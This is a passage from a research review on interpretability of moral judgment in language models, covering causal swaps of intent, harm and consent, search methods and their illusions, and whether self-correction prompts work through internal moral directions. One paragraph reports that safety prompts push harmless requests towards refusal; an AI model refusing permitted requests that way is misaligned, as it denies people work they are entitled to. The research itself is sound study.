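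The same paper tested whether a verdict could still change after the reasoning was complete by challenging 40 finished responses from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with three kinds of persuasion. The models reported a changed or modified judgment in 68% of challenges when their reasoning had kept to one theory, and in 88% when it had moved between theories. Later text can evidently change these models' verdicts. But appeals to authority succeeded at least 95% of the time in both groups, so some of the changes may reflect deference to the user more than a new assessment of the case.

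## Whether intent, harm and consent act as separate causes of a verdict

A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, but people condemn only the attacker, because the surgeon's patient agreed to the operation. Patching experiments can show roughly when the difference between two such acts reaches the last token, but not whether the model represents harm, intent and consent separately and then combines them, or forms a single overall evaluation of the act.

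Psychologists have found that people treat these considerations separately. For example, people judge a failed murder, which has intent but little harm, more severely than an accidental killing (*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, 2026). People also judge harm more harshly when it is a means than when it is a side effect, even when the consequences are identical (*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it uses his death as a means, while diverting the trolley onto a track where he is standing kills him as a side effect.

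### Do models' verdicts respond to these variables?

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 62 moral stories from psychology papers and had experts mark features such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect. For each feature, they compared how readily a model called the act permissible in stories with and without it. No model was clearly more permissive when the harm was a side effect, although people generally are. ChatGPT, Claude-v1 and GPT-4 were more permissive when the harm would have happened anyway. The stories being compared also differed in other ways, which could have hidden an effect.

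Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, compared eight versions of each story. In one story, an architect can renovate a park, but residents would temporarily lose the use of it. The versions vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or inevitable, and whether it results from acting or from failing to prevent it. Across ten such scenarios, GPT-4, Claude-2 and 100 people rated the conduct less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Whether the character acted or failed to intervene made no clear difference to the people's ratings or the models'.

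This is better evidence that verdicts depend on whether harm is a means or a side effect, but the models may have responded partly to wording, since the published examples of harm as a means contain the phrase "As a means to". GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and Fränken and colleagues had to supervise the writing because GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish means from side effects.

A model's verdicts can always respond correctly to intent, harm and consent even if the model does not store these variables separately. Under the rule "an act is wrong if there is harm without consent", a model would give the same verdicts whether it represented harm and consent separately and combined them or had one detector for each of their four combinations.

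### Swapping consent without copying the verdict

An interchange intervention can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the base case is a boxer hitting an opponent who agreed to the match, which involves both harm and consent. The source case is a guest straightening a picture in a neighbour's hall without asking, which involves neither. Both acts are permissible under the rule.

The researcher runs the model on the boxing case, but replaces the part of its state that supposedly holds consent with the corresponding part from the picture case. If the hypothesis is right, the model now represents harm without consent and should answer "wrong". Copying a stored verdict or the whole state would not produce this answer, because the verdict is "permissible" in both cases.

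Other pairs of cases are less informative. The table compares the expected results if the swap changes consent, copies the source's verdict, or does nothing.

| Base | Source | Swap changes consent | Swap copies verdict | Swap does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, consent | No harm, no consent | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Harm, no consent | No harm, consent | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
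| Harm, no consent | No harm, no consent | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| No harm, consent | Harm, no consent | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| No harm, consent | No harm, no consent | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Four kinds of case give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. If a researcher used all 16 equally often, a swap that only copied the source's verdict would give the predicted answer on 12 of them, for an interchange intervention accuracy of 75%. A swap that did nothing would also score 75%. The pair in the first row is the only one on which the consent hypothesis predicts a different answer from both alternatives.

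That pair isn't enough alone, because a swap that pushed every verdict towards "wrong" would pass it. The last row guards against this with the same change to consent in a case without harm, where the verdict should stay "permissible". An accuracy score for consent therefore means little unless researchers report it separately for each kind of pair.

### How distributed alignment search finds a variable

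Nobody knows in advance which part of a model's state holds consent, if any part does. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it by learning a rotation R of the state. After the rotation, the first k coordinates should carry the variable and the others should carry everything else. The swap is

h̃ = R⁻¹ [first k coordinates of R·h(source), remaining coordinates of R·h(base)]

The language model then continues its run from h̃. For each training pair, the causal model gives the answer the swap should produce, and the search adjusts R by gradient descent to make that answer more probable. The language model's weights don't change. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on pairs the search hasn't seen. They usually have to choose k by trial, but *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns k.

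If k is 1, the formula reduces to a patch along a single direction v of length 1:

h̃ = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base)) v

This sets the base state's position along v to the source's value and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas steering adds the same amount of v to every state.

Geiger and colleagues showed that DAS can find intermediate steps of a computation. They trained a small network to decide whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". DAS found separate parts of the network's internal state for the two inner comparisons, with an interchange accuracy of 100%. These parts held only the results of the comparisons and could not be broken down into the items compared.

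A second experiment had the same perfect score for a different reason. A language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, as when "dog" becomes "mammal". DAS found what looked like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, but on closer inspection it consisted of two records of which words had appeared. A "consent" variable could likewise be a record of words such as "agreed" and "asked". To check for this, researchers would need to find the variable in cases that express consent in one way and test it in cases that express it quite differently, for example by a gesture or a signed form.

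### The nearest experiments on moral variables

There appears to be no published experiment that swaps intent, harm or consent in this way and reports an interchange accuracy. The closest work uses steering. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, studied how models assign responsibility and blame, using five variables from psychological theories:

- intention: whether the agent performed the action deliberately
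- voluntariness: whether the agent acted without coercion or pressure
- foreknowledge: whether the agent knew, or should have foreseen, the outcome
- controllability: whether the agent was able to prevent the outcome
- obligation: whether the agent had a duty to prevent it

In one of the stories, a general orders an artillery strike without knowing that workers are cleaning the target building. The platoon leader knows about the workers but picks that building anyway. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". "Intention" here refers to the action, not the harm, so someone can act intentionally without wanting anyone to be hurt.

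Yu, Kong and colleagues trained probes for the five variables in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They turned each probe's weights into a direction and removed most of its overlap with the other four. Each model reasoned step by step, and the researchers added or subtracted the direction just before the model wrote its rating. A question counted as a success only if strengthening the variable raised the rating and weakening it lowered the rating. If the rating was already "no" or "high", they tested only one of these changes. To pass, a variable had to succeed on significantly more than half of the questions in each of three comparisons: with the unsteered model, a random direction, and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

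Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the network's depth. Foreknowledge passed for both ratings in the two Llama models but only for responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability passed least often. At 60% depth, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, variable and rating passed, compared with six at 20% depth and nine at the last layer.

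These are demanding tests of whether a direction can move a rating, and the random and shuffled controls rule out simple disturbance as the explanation. They are weaker evidence for separate variables, because the prediction for all five is that more of the variable means more blame. A direction that partly meant "blame this person more", or that made the word "high" more likely, would also pass. Removing overlap among the five directions reduces this problem, but it doesn't remove each direction's overlap with blame. The state just before the rating probably also reflects the coming rating.

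An interchange experiment could test how the variables combine. The benchmark partly draws on a theory of blame by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which duty and the ability to prevent harm are central only when the conduct was unintentional. If a model worked this way, swapping obligation should change its blame for accidents much more than its blame for deliberate acts. A direction that simply raised blame would not be expected to produce this difference.

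*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* offers a more indirect comparison. When the mechanism in trolley problems varied, with versions involving deception, bribery and hypnosis, the descriptions of the most active neurons changed to match. But the ranking of ethics-labelled neurons didn't differ detectably between these problems and ones where only the identities of the people involved varied. This suggests that the model registers what happened in each version, but not that it uses this information to reach its verdict.

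### Harm can change perceived intent

Harm and intent may not be independent of each other, whereas the simple rule about harm and consent treats its two inputs as independent. In the Knobe effect, a side effect seems more intentional when it is harmful, even if the agent's attitude is the same. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* describes people as inferring from suffering that someone intended it.

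Raimondi and colleagues tested models on 80 short scenarios. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. Other scenarios have helpful side effects. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for harmful side effects.

| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version | Fine-tuned, with one state from the base version |
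|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The difference was 3.15 in an earlier study of 22 people, 6.07 in the fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B, and 0.39 in its base version. The fine-tuned models' judgments of intent therefore depend on harm, much as people's do.

These results don't show whether harm affects the models' judgment of intent through a separate internal variable. The last column gives the lowest difference after replacing the state at any single layer, which replaces everything the model has computed about the story, including harm and intent. The difference would therefore disappear even if the patched model could no longer judge intent at all. Average scores on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but these benchmarks don't test whether the patched model still rates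 a deliberate killing as more intentional than an accident.

If harm influences perceived intent and both influence the verdict, swapping harm alone will change the verdict by two routes. To measure the direct route, a researcher would have to swap harm and then restore the base case's value of intent at a later layer. Otherwise, the researcher could attribute to harm an effect that comes from intent.

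### Who bears the harm

Liga and colleagues use 23 twin pairs to isolate a different variable, which is who bears the consequence of an action. The two versions in each pair share a scenario and nearly all their words, but other people bear the consequence in the moral version and the agent bears it in the prudential version. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while driving off without fastening your own is mainly a matter of prudence. Language models rather than people checked the labels.

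The models clearly represent the difference, since a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version in 90% of the twins. The verdicts were less consistent. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, the gap between verdicts on the better and worse conduct was larger when others bore the harm, and it was not smaller in any.

Liga and colleagues then fixed a few hundred neurons in each model at their average values, choosing those that best distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms. This weakened the verdicts on both versions of the twins by about the same amount. The moral version lost more only in the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and only without the word "morally", by one or two percentage points. The neurons therefore seem to respond to the danger described more than to who faces it. This fits the idea of a general evaluation pathway,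 but the larger gaps for harm to others must come from something else in the models that the experiment didn't find.

The twins also come close to testing consent. A driver who leaves off their own seatbelt has chosen the risk, but a child left unbelted has not, so the pairs change both who is harmed and whether that person accepted the danger. A case in which an adult passenger insists on riding without a belt would separate the two, because the passenger bears the risk but has agreed to it. Some of the main moral pairs are also about consent, but the main tests pool them with pairs about harm, fairness, honesty, property and loyalty.

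### When the search finds a variable that the model doesn't use

A successful swap would still face an objection from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*: a search for a direction that changes the output can create a causal pathway instead of finding one. They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

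output = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

The output is always x. The first number carries x but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 3, and the direction points equally along the first two numbers. Patching along it changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the patch had swapped x. But the network normally gets its answer from the third number, which the patch doesn't change. The patch instead takes information about x from the first number and passes it to the output through the second, which is normally dormant.

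In a moral experiment, one part of the direction DAS finds might track consent without affecting the verdict, while another part could change the verdict but normally stays constant. Training would favor combining them, because DAS learns whatever produces the required answer.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands milk to someone, the model normally names Mary as the recipient. They patched in internal states from sentences that introduce the two names in the opposite order, which should shift the model's preference to John.

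| What they patched | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons of one layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction that DAS found among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction that DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Two other results cast doubt on the second row, which would look like a discovery on its own. Patching one direction among the neurons had a large effect, but patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when the researchers removed its disconnected part, though removing it should make no difference if the model used the direction. The residual-stream direction passed the equivalent check, with a fall of 127.5% after they removed its disconnected part.

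Makelov and colleagues argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and they recommend the two comparisons in the table as checks. They concede that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in their three-number network, because rotating the hidden numbers gives the "illusory" direction the role of the real one. In a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix different components, such as a layer's neurons and the residual stream.

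The search can also swap too much. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Boundless DAS used 14.88% of the dimensions at one location to represent the position of a name, and 46.87% at another to represent the correct name. Swapping nearly half of the dimensions may transfer much more than the intended variable. The boxing example offers some protection against this, since copying everything from the picture case would give "permissible" instead of the predicted "wrong".

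Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS can only rotate the state, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, also allows reversible maps that bend and stretch the space. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on such maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm. A model that forms one overall impression of an act would then count as computing harm and consent separately.

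The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps on the same kind of name task and reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

A simple control for moral variables is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search finds "consent" there too, its success is not evidence that the trained model learned the variable. Restricting the search to rotations makes that outcome less likely, but it assumes that models encode consent linearly. If they don't, a linear search could fail even though the model uses consent in every verdict.

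## Whether moral self-correction prompts work through internal moral directions

A user can often change a model's answer to a morally loaded question by adding an instruction such as "please do not be biased". If the new answer is less biased or toxic, and nobody told the model what was wrong with the first one, researchers call this intrinsic moral self-correction. In extrinsic self-correction, a person or another model points out the fault. Ganguli and colleagues introduced the intrinsic version in 2023.

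Moral self-correction prompts matter to the dispute about moral directions because they change a model's answer without anyone editing its internal states, so every state involved is one that real text produces. The model and the question stay the same, so the instruction must have changed the model's internal state. If moral directions drive answers in ordinary use, the prompt should move that state along such a direction, and cancelling the movement should restore the original answer.

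### The superficial hypothesis

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, looked for this movement in Mistral-7B and found little of it. To measure toxicity, they trained a one-layer classifier on online comments and took its weights for "non-toxic" as a direction n. They then scored the state at each layer by its cosine distance from n:

distance = 1 − cos(h, n)

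The distance runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Social bias is harder to detect from vocabulary, so for bias they measured how similar the state was to the states for ten biased statements, such as a sentence that assumes a nurse is a woman.

The instructions made no clear difference in the early layers. The states improved only slightly in later layers, starting at layer 23 for the toxicity task and layer 15 for the bias tasks. On the toxicity task, the best distance was about 0.98 and the worst 1.03. Even an instruction that revealed the correct answer, which raised accuracy to 100%, didn't eliminate the measured bias.

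The written answers also looked superficial. In 87% of 300 sampled cases, the model followed a similar pattern, usually keeping the toxic phrase and adding harmless text after it. For example, when one sentence reported that a goalkeeper had called the opposing team cowards, the revision repeated the insult and added that many people found it insensitive. Liu and colleagues conclude that the prompt opens a "conditional probability path" to a better answer without removing the immoral content from the model's states. They call this the superficial hypothesis.

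The internal evidence for this claim is weaker than it looks. If the state's length stays constant, a change of 0.05 in the distance means that the state has moved along n by 5% of its length. Yu and colleagues steered questionnaire ratings with perturbation ratios starting at 5%. The result for the instruction that gave away the answer also raises doubt about the measure. If the score stays far from its minimum even when the prompt settles the answer, it may not track what determines the answer.

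Liu and colleagues also scored the bias of attention heads and neurons separately. On the multiple-choice bias questions, the heads' output became less biased each time the instruction was repeated, while the neurons' output ended up more biased than it had been without any instruction. They take this to suggest that the prompt only rearranges associations between words. But accuracy peaked in the first round, when the neurons' output was still less biased than it had been without the instruction. Their output became more biased than that in the second round.

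The small differences between states were also predictive. A classifier using the bias scores at the first 28 layers could predict, with 88 to 98% accuracy, whether a second instruction would correct an answer that the first had left wrong. This doesn't show that the bias scores cause the correction, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the states barely matter.

### Correcting an answer without diagnosing the fault

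A second line of evidence comes from asking models about their own corrections. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) used the social-bias benchmark BBQ. In one question, Mark and Margaret see a small child crying alone in a playground, and the model has to say who lacks empathy. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "not answerable". Telling Mistral-7B to avoid stereotypes raised its accuracy from 59% to 87% on questions about age and from 69% to 88% on questions about disability.

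The researchers then asked the model which group the text stereotyped. For four of six kinds of bias, it did worse when the prompt included the self-correction exchange than when it didn't. They also asked it to pick the less toxic of two of its own responses, and it chose correctly less often than self-correction had reduced toxicity. The paper concludes that moral self-correction is not an innate ability and rests on shallow associations.

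In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that only 63 to 67% of successful corrections came with a correct answer to a yes/no question diagnosing the stereotype. Llama-3.2-3B answered 61 to 63% of such questions correctly overall, so a successful correction seems to be little evidence that the model can diagnose the problem. They also fine-tuned small Llama models on short texts that described a situation, stated that a stereotype was present and recommended how to act. Leaving out the statement about the stereotype gave the best self-correction in nine of ten comparisons. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes self-correction prompts as often brittle, and proposes training models to work out why a text is wrong.

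A model may use moral information to correct a response even if it can't identify what was wrong with it. OLMo-3 used its moral subspace much more for judgments than for refusals, and a model's use of moral information may likewise differ between correcting a response and diagnosing the problem.

Models could also improve on BBQ without using any moral information. The correct answer in these experiments was always some version of "not answerable", so an instruction that only made the model reluctant to commit would appear to reduce bias. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) addresses the same problem for steering. It builds one version of its bias direction with a "non-committal" direction removed, and also evaluates models on questions whose answer is in the text. A model that has only become more reluctant to commit should do worse on those questions.

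Safety prompts seem to work in a similar way. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they push both harmful and harmless requests towards refusal without making the two noticeably easier to tell apart. Suppose a harmful request scores 6, a harmless one scores 2, and the model refuses anything above 7. A prompt that adds 2 to both scores makes the model refuse the harmful request, but the gap is still 4. Such a shift would explain how a model can correct its answers without improving at diagnosis. It would also be a real movement along an internal direction, which the word "superficial" tends to obscure.

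### Why repeating the instruction stops helping

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, ask why the prompts work if they are superficial. They develop an idea from *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024) that the instruction activates a moral concept, which makes the model less uncertain, and its answers then stabilize. When they repeated the instruction to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. An immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8 immediately made the model's internal states more toxic, regardless of the earlier rounds.

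Their formal argument splits the probability of an answer y to an input x by whether the active concept c is moral or immoral:

p(y | x) = p(y | moral, x) p(moral | x) + p(y | immoral, x) p(immoral | x)

Suppose the model writes a harmless answer 95% of the time under the moral concept and 30% of the time under the immoral one. If the instruction raises the probability of the moral concept from 50% to 90%, harmless answers rise from 62.5% to 88.5%. This calculation uses a rule of probability that holds for any way of dividing the cases in two, such as into long and short inputs, so it can't show that the model computes a moral concept.

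The empirical link has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues used the change in the toxicity score at each layer between two rounds of a conversation to predict whether uncertainty had fallen, and were right 83% of the time. But the toxicity score and uncertainty both tend to fall over successive rounds, so a classifier could do well just by detecting which round came later. A control using only the round numbers would show how much of the accuracy round order could explain. Liu and colleagues leave the causal relationships to future research and interpret their results as support for the superficial hypothesis.

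### Replacing the prompt with a vector

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for the opposite view: the prompt works by steering the model along a moral direction. They tested six models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters. Each model completed a sentence or proposed an action in a short story, and then revised what it had written. Besides the usual corrections, there were instructions to make the text toxic or the action immoral. These are the changes after one revision, with both scores running from 0 to 1:

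| Instruction | Score | Before | Change, strong wording | Change, weak wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it non-toxic | Toxicity | 0.22 to 0.65 | −0.13 to −0.41 | −0.11 to −0.36 |
| Make it toxic | Toxicity | 0.02 to 0.04 | +0.58 to +0.85 | +0.07 to +0.21 |
| Make the action moral | Morality | 0.85 to 0.92 | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.09 to +0.13 |
| Make the action immoral | Morality | 0.85 to 0.91 | −0.79 to −0.90 | −0.72 to −0.87 |

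The gains in morality are small partly because the models started close to the maximum.

Lee and colleagues then measured what each prompt had changed inside the model:

shift = average state over the revised answer − average state over the first answer

This shift aligned with ordinary steering vectors, such as the difference in means between non-toxic and toxic texts, and the sign of the alignment followed the instruction across nearly all layers. The alignment held when the steering vectors came from different collections of text. It was weaker for a neutral instruction to be more concise, and close to zero for random directions.

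The random directions are easy to beat as a baseline. Lee and colleagues averaged the cosine over 100 draws, so positive and negative values cancelled to about 0.001, whereas a single random direction typically has a cosine of around 0.02 in size. The neutral instruction is a better control, but it doesn't mention quality. An instruction such as "Make this more polished" would test whether the shift is moral or a general improvement, which matters because the detoxifying prompt also includes a request for text that is "clear" and "respectful".

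The bigger problem is that they measured the shift by averaging over the words of the two answers. The revised answer is less toxic, so its states should differ from those of the first answer along a toxicity direction, however the prompt produced the revision. The shift might look much the same if a person had rewritten the answer and the model had only read it. Measuring at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would avoid this.

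Besides measuring alignment, Lee and colleagues averaged the shift caused by the self-correction instruction over 200 other prompts, then added it to the model's states with no such instruction in the text. At its best setting, the added shift reduced toxicity more than the strong prompt did in all six models. When used to increase toxicity, it had a larger effect than the strong prompt in five. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) also found that prompts reduced bias less effectively than interventions on internal representations.

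So the shift is enough to change what a model writes. The comparison with the prompt may favor the shift, because Lee and colleagues report the strongest effect for each model and vector over all the layers and strengths they tried, but they tested only two versions of the prompt. They used random vectors as controls for the alignment but not for the steering, and they give fluency scores only for the prompts. Broken text can score low on toxicity, so the drop in toxicity could partly reflect damage to the text. Damage is less likely to explain the increase in toxicity, so that result is more convincing.

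If the prompt works by producing this shift, then adding the shift at the size the prompt produces should have about the same effect as the prompt, not a larger one. A much larger effect suggests that the added shift was bigger than the prompt's, or that the vector was added at tokens the prompt doesn't affect in the same way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a suitable control, on a non-moral task, that tests whether steering still works at the size of the natural difference between two prompts.

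### How a slight change can also be a perfect match

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because one compares the non-toxic direction with the whole state and the other compares it with the change the prompt makes to that state. Suppose a state has a length of 100 and a component of −3 along the non-toxic direction, and the prompt moves that component to +2 while leaving everything else alone. The cosine distance between the state and the direction falls from 1.03 to 0.98, the same figures that led to the superficial hypothesis. But the change points exactly along the non-toxic direction, so its cosine with that direction is 1.

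Neither measure tests whether the change affects the model's answer. A movement of 5 units could decide the answer, or it could be a side effect of reading the word "non-toxic" in the instruction. Low similarity wouldn't resolve this either, because in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), different methods learned steering vectors that had little similarity to each other, even at layers where each reproduced the prompt's internal states well.

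A prompt may also change a model's states in ways that no single added vector can. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared a model's states on the same material under two questions, such as what topic a story is about and what emotion it expresses. Adding one constant vector to every state explained the largest share of the difference. But a constant vector leaves the distances between stories unchanged, so it can't regroup them by emotion. Transformations that also mix the states' dimensions came much closer to the grouping produced by the second question, and they also brought the model's answers closer to those it gives under that question.

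If moral prompts are similar to each other, an average shift could capture a general tendency towards harmless text and miss effects that depend on the particular case. That would also fit the finding that prompts separate ethical theories in cases where vectors don't.

### Removing the shift while the prompt stays

To find out whether the prompt needs the shift, a researcher would leave the instruction in place, reset the state's position along the shift to its value without the instruction, and see how much of the correction disappears:

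share lost = (toxicity with prompt, shift removed − toxicity with prompt) / (toxicity without prompt − toxicity with prompt)

In Qwen2.5-7B, the strong prompt lowered toxicity from 0.57 to 0.19. If removing the shift were to raise toxicity to 0.50, the prompt would have lost 0.31/0.38, or 82%, of its effect. If toxicity stayed at 0.19, the prompt would have worked in some other way, or through copies of the same information that the removal missed. Neither Lee and colleagues' paper nor the paper that proposed the superficial hypothesis includes this test, and no one else appears to have published it for a moral self-correction prompt.

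*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a good reason not to assume that moral self-correction prompts work through internal moral directions. Tsui studied mostly mathematical mistakes and found that models often fixed an error in the user's message but overlooked the identical error in their own answer. Tsui subtracted the average state in the second situation from the average in the first and steered along the difference. This made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of their own errors, while random vectors of the same length mostly had little effect at moderate steering strengths.

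Adding the word "Wait" after the error also worked, closing 89% of the gap on average across 14 models. If models normally corrected themselves through the steering direction, "Wait" should have moved the state the same way, but it hardly did. Steering worked best at 1 to 3 times the average difference, while "Wait" moved the state by only 0.09 times that difference in Llama and 0.01 times in Qwen. Tsui concludes that there are at least two nearly independent routes to self-correction. The measurement covers one layer, so "Wait" might still act on the same direction in other layers. Even so, a vector that produces self-correction need not be the one through which a prompt works, and the same could be true of the moral shift.

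The closest thing to a removal test comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studied spontaneous self-correction. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returned to the question after steering had pushed it off topic. Setting 26 SAE features to zero reduced the rate of these corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. The features seem to contribute, but corrections still occurred at about three quarters of the original rate without them.

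If a researcher removed a moral prompt's shift only once, at the prompt's last token, this might have no effect even if the prompt works entirely through that shift, because attention heads can attend to the instruction again and recreate it. The researcher would need to remove the shift at every layer where it reappears and throughout the answer. They would also need to do the same with the shift from the "more concise" instruction, to measure how much damage such a heavy intervention causes by itself.
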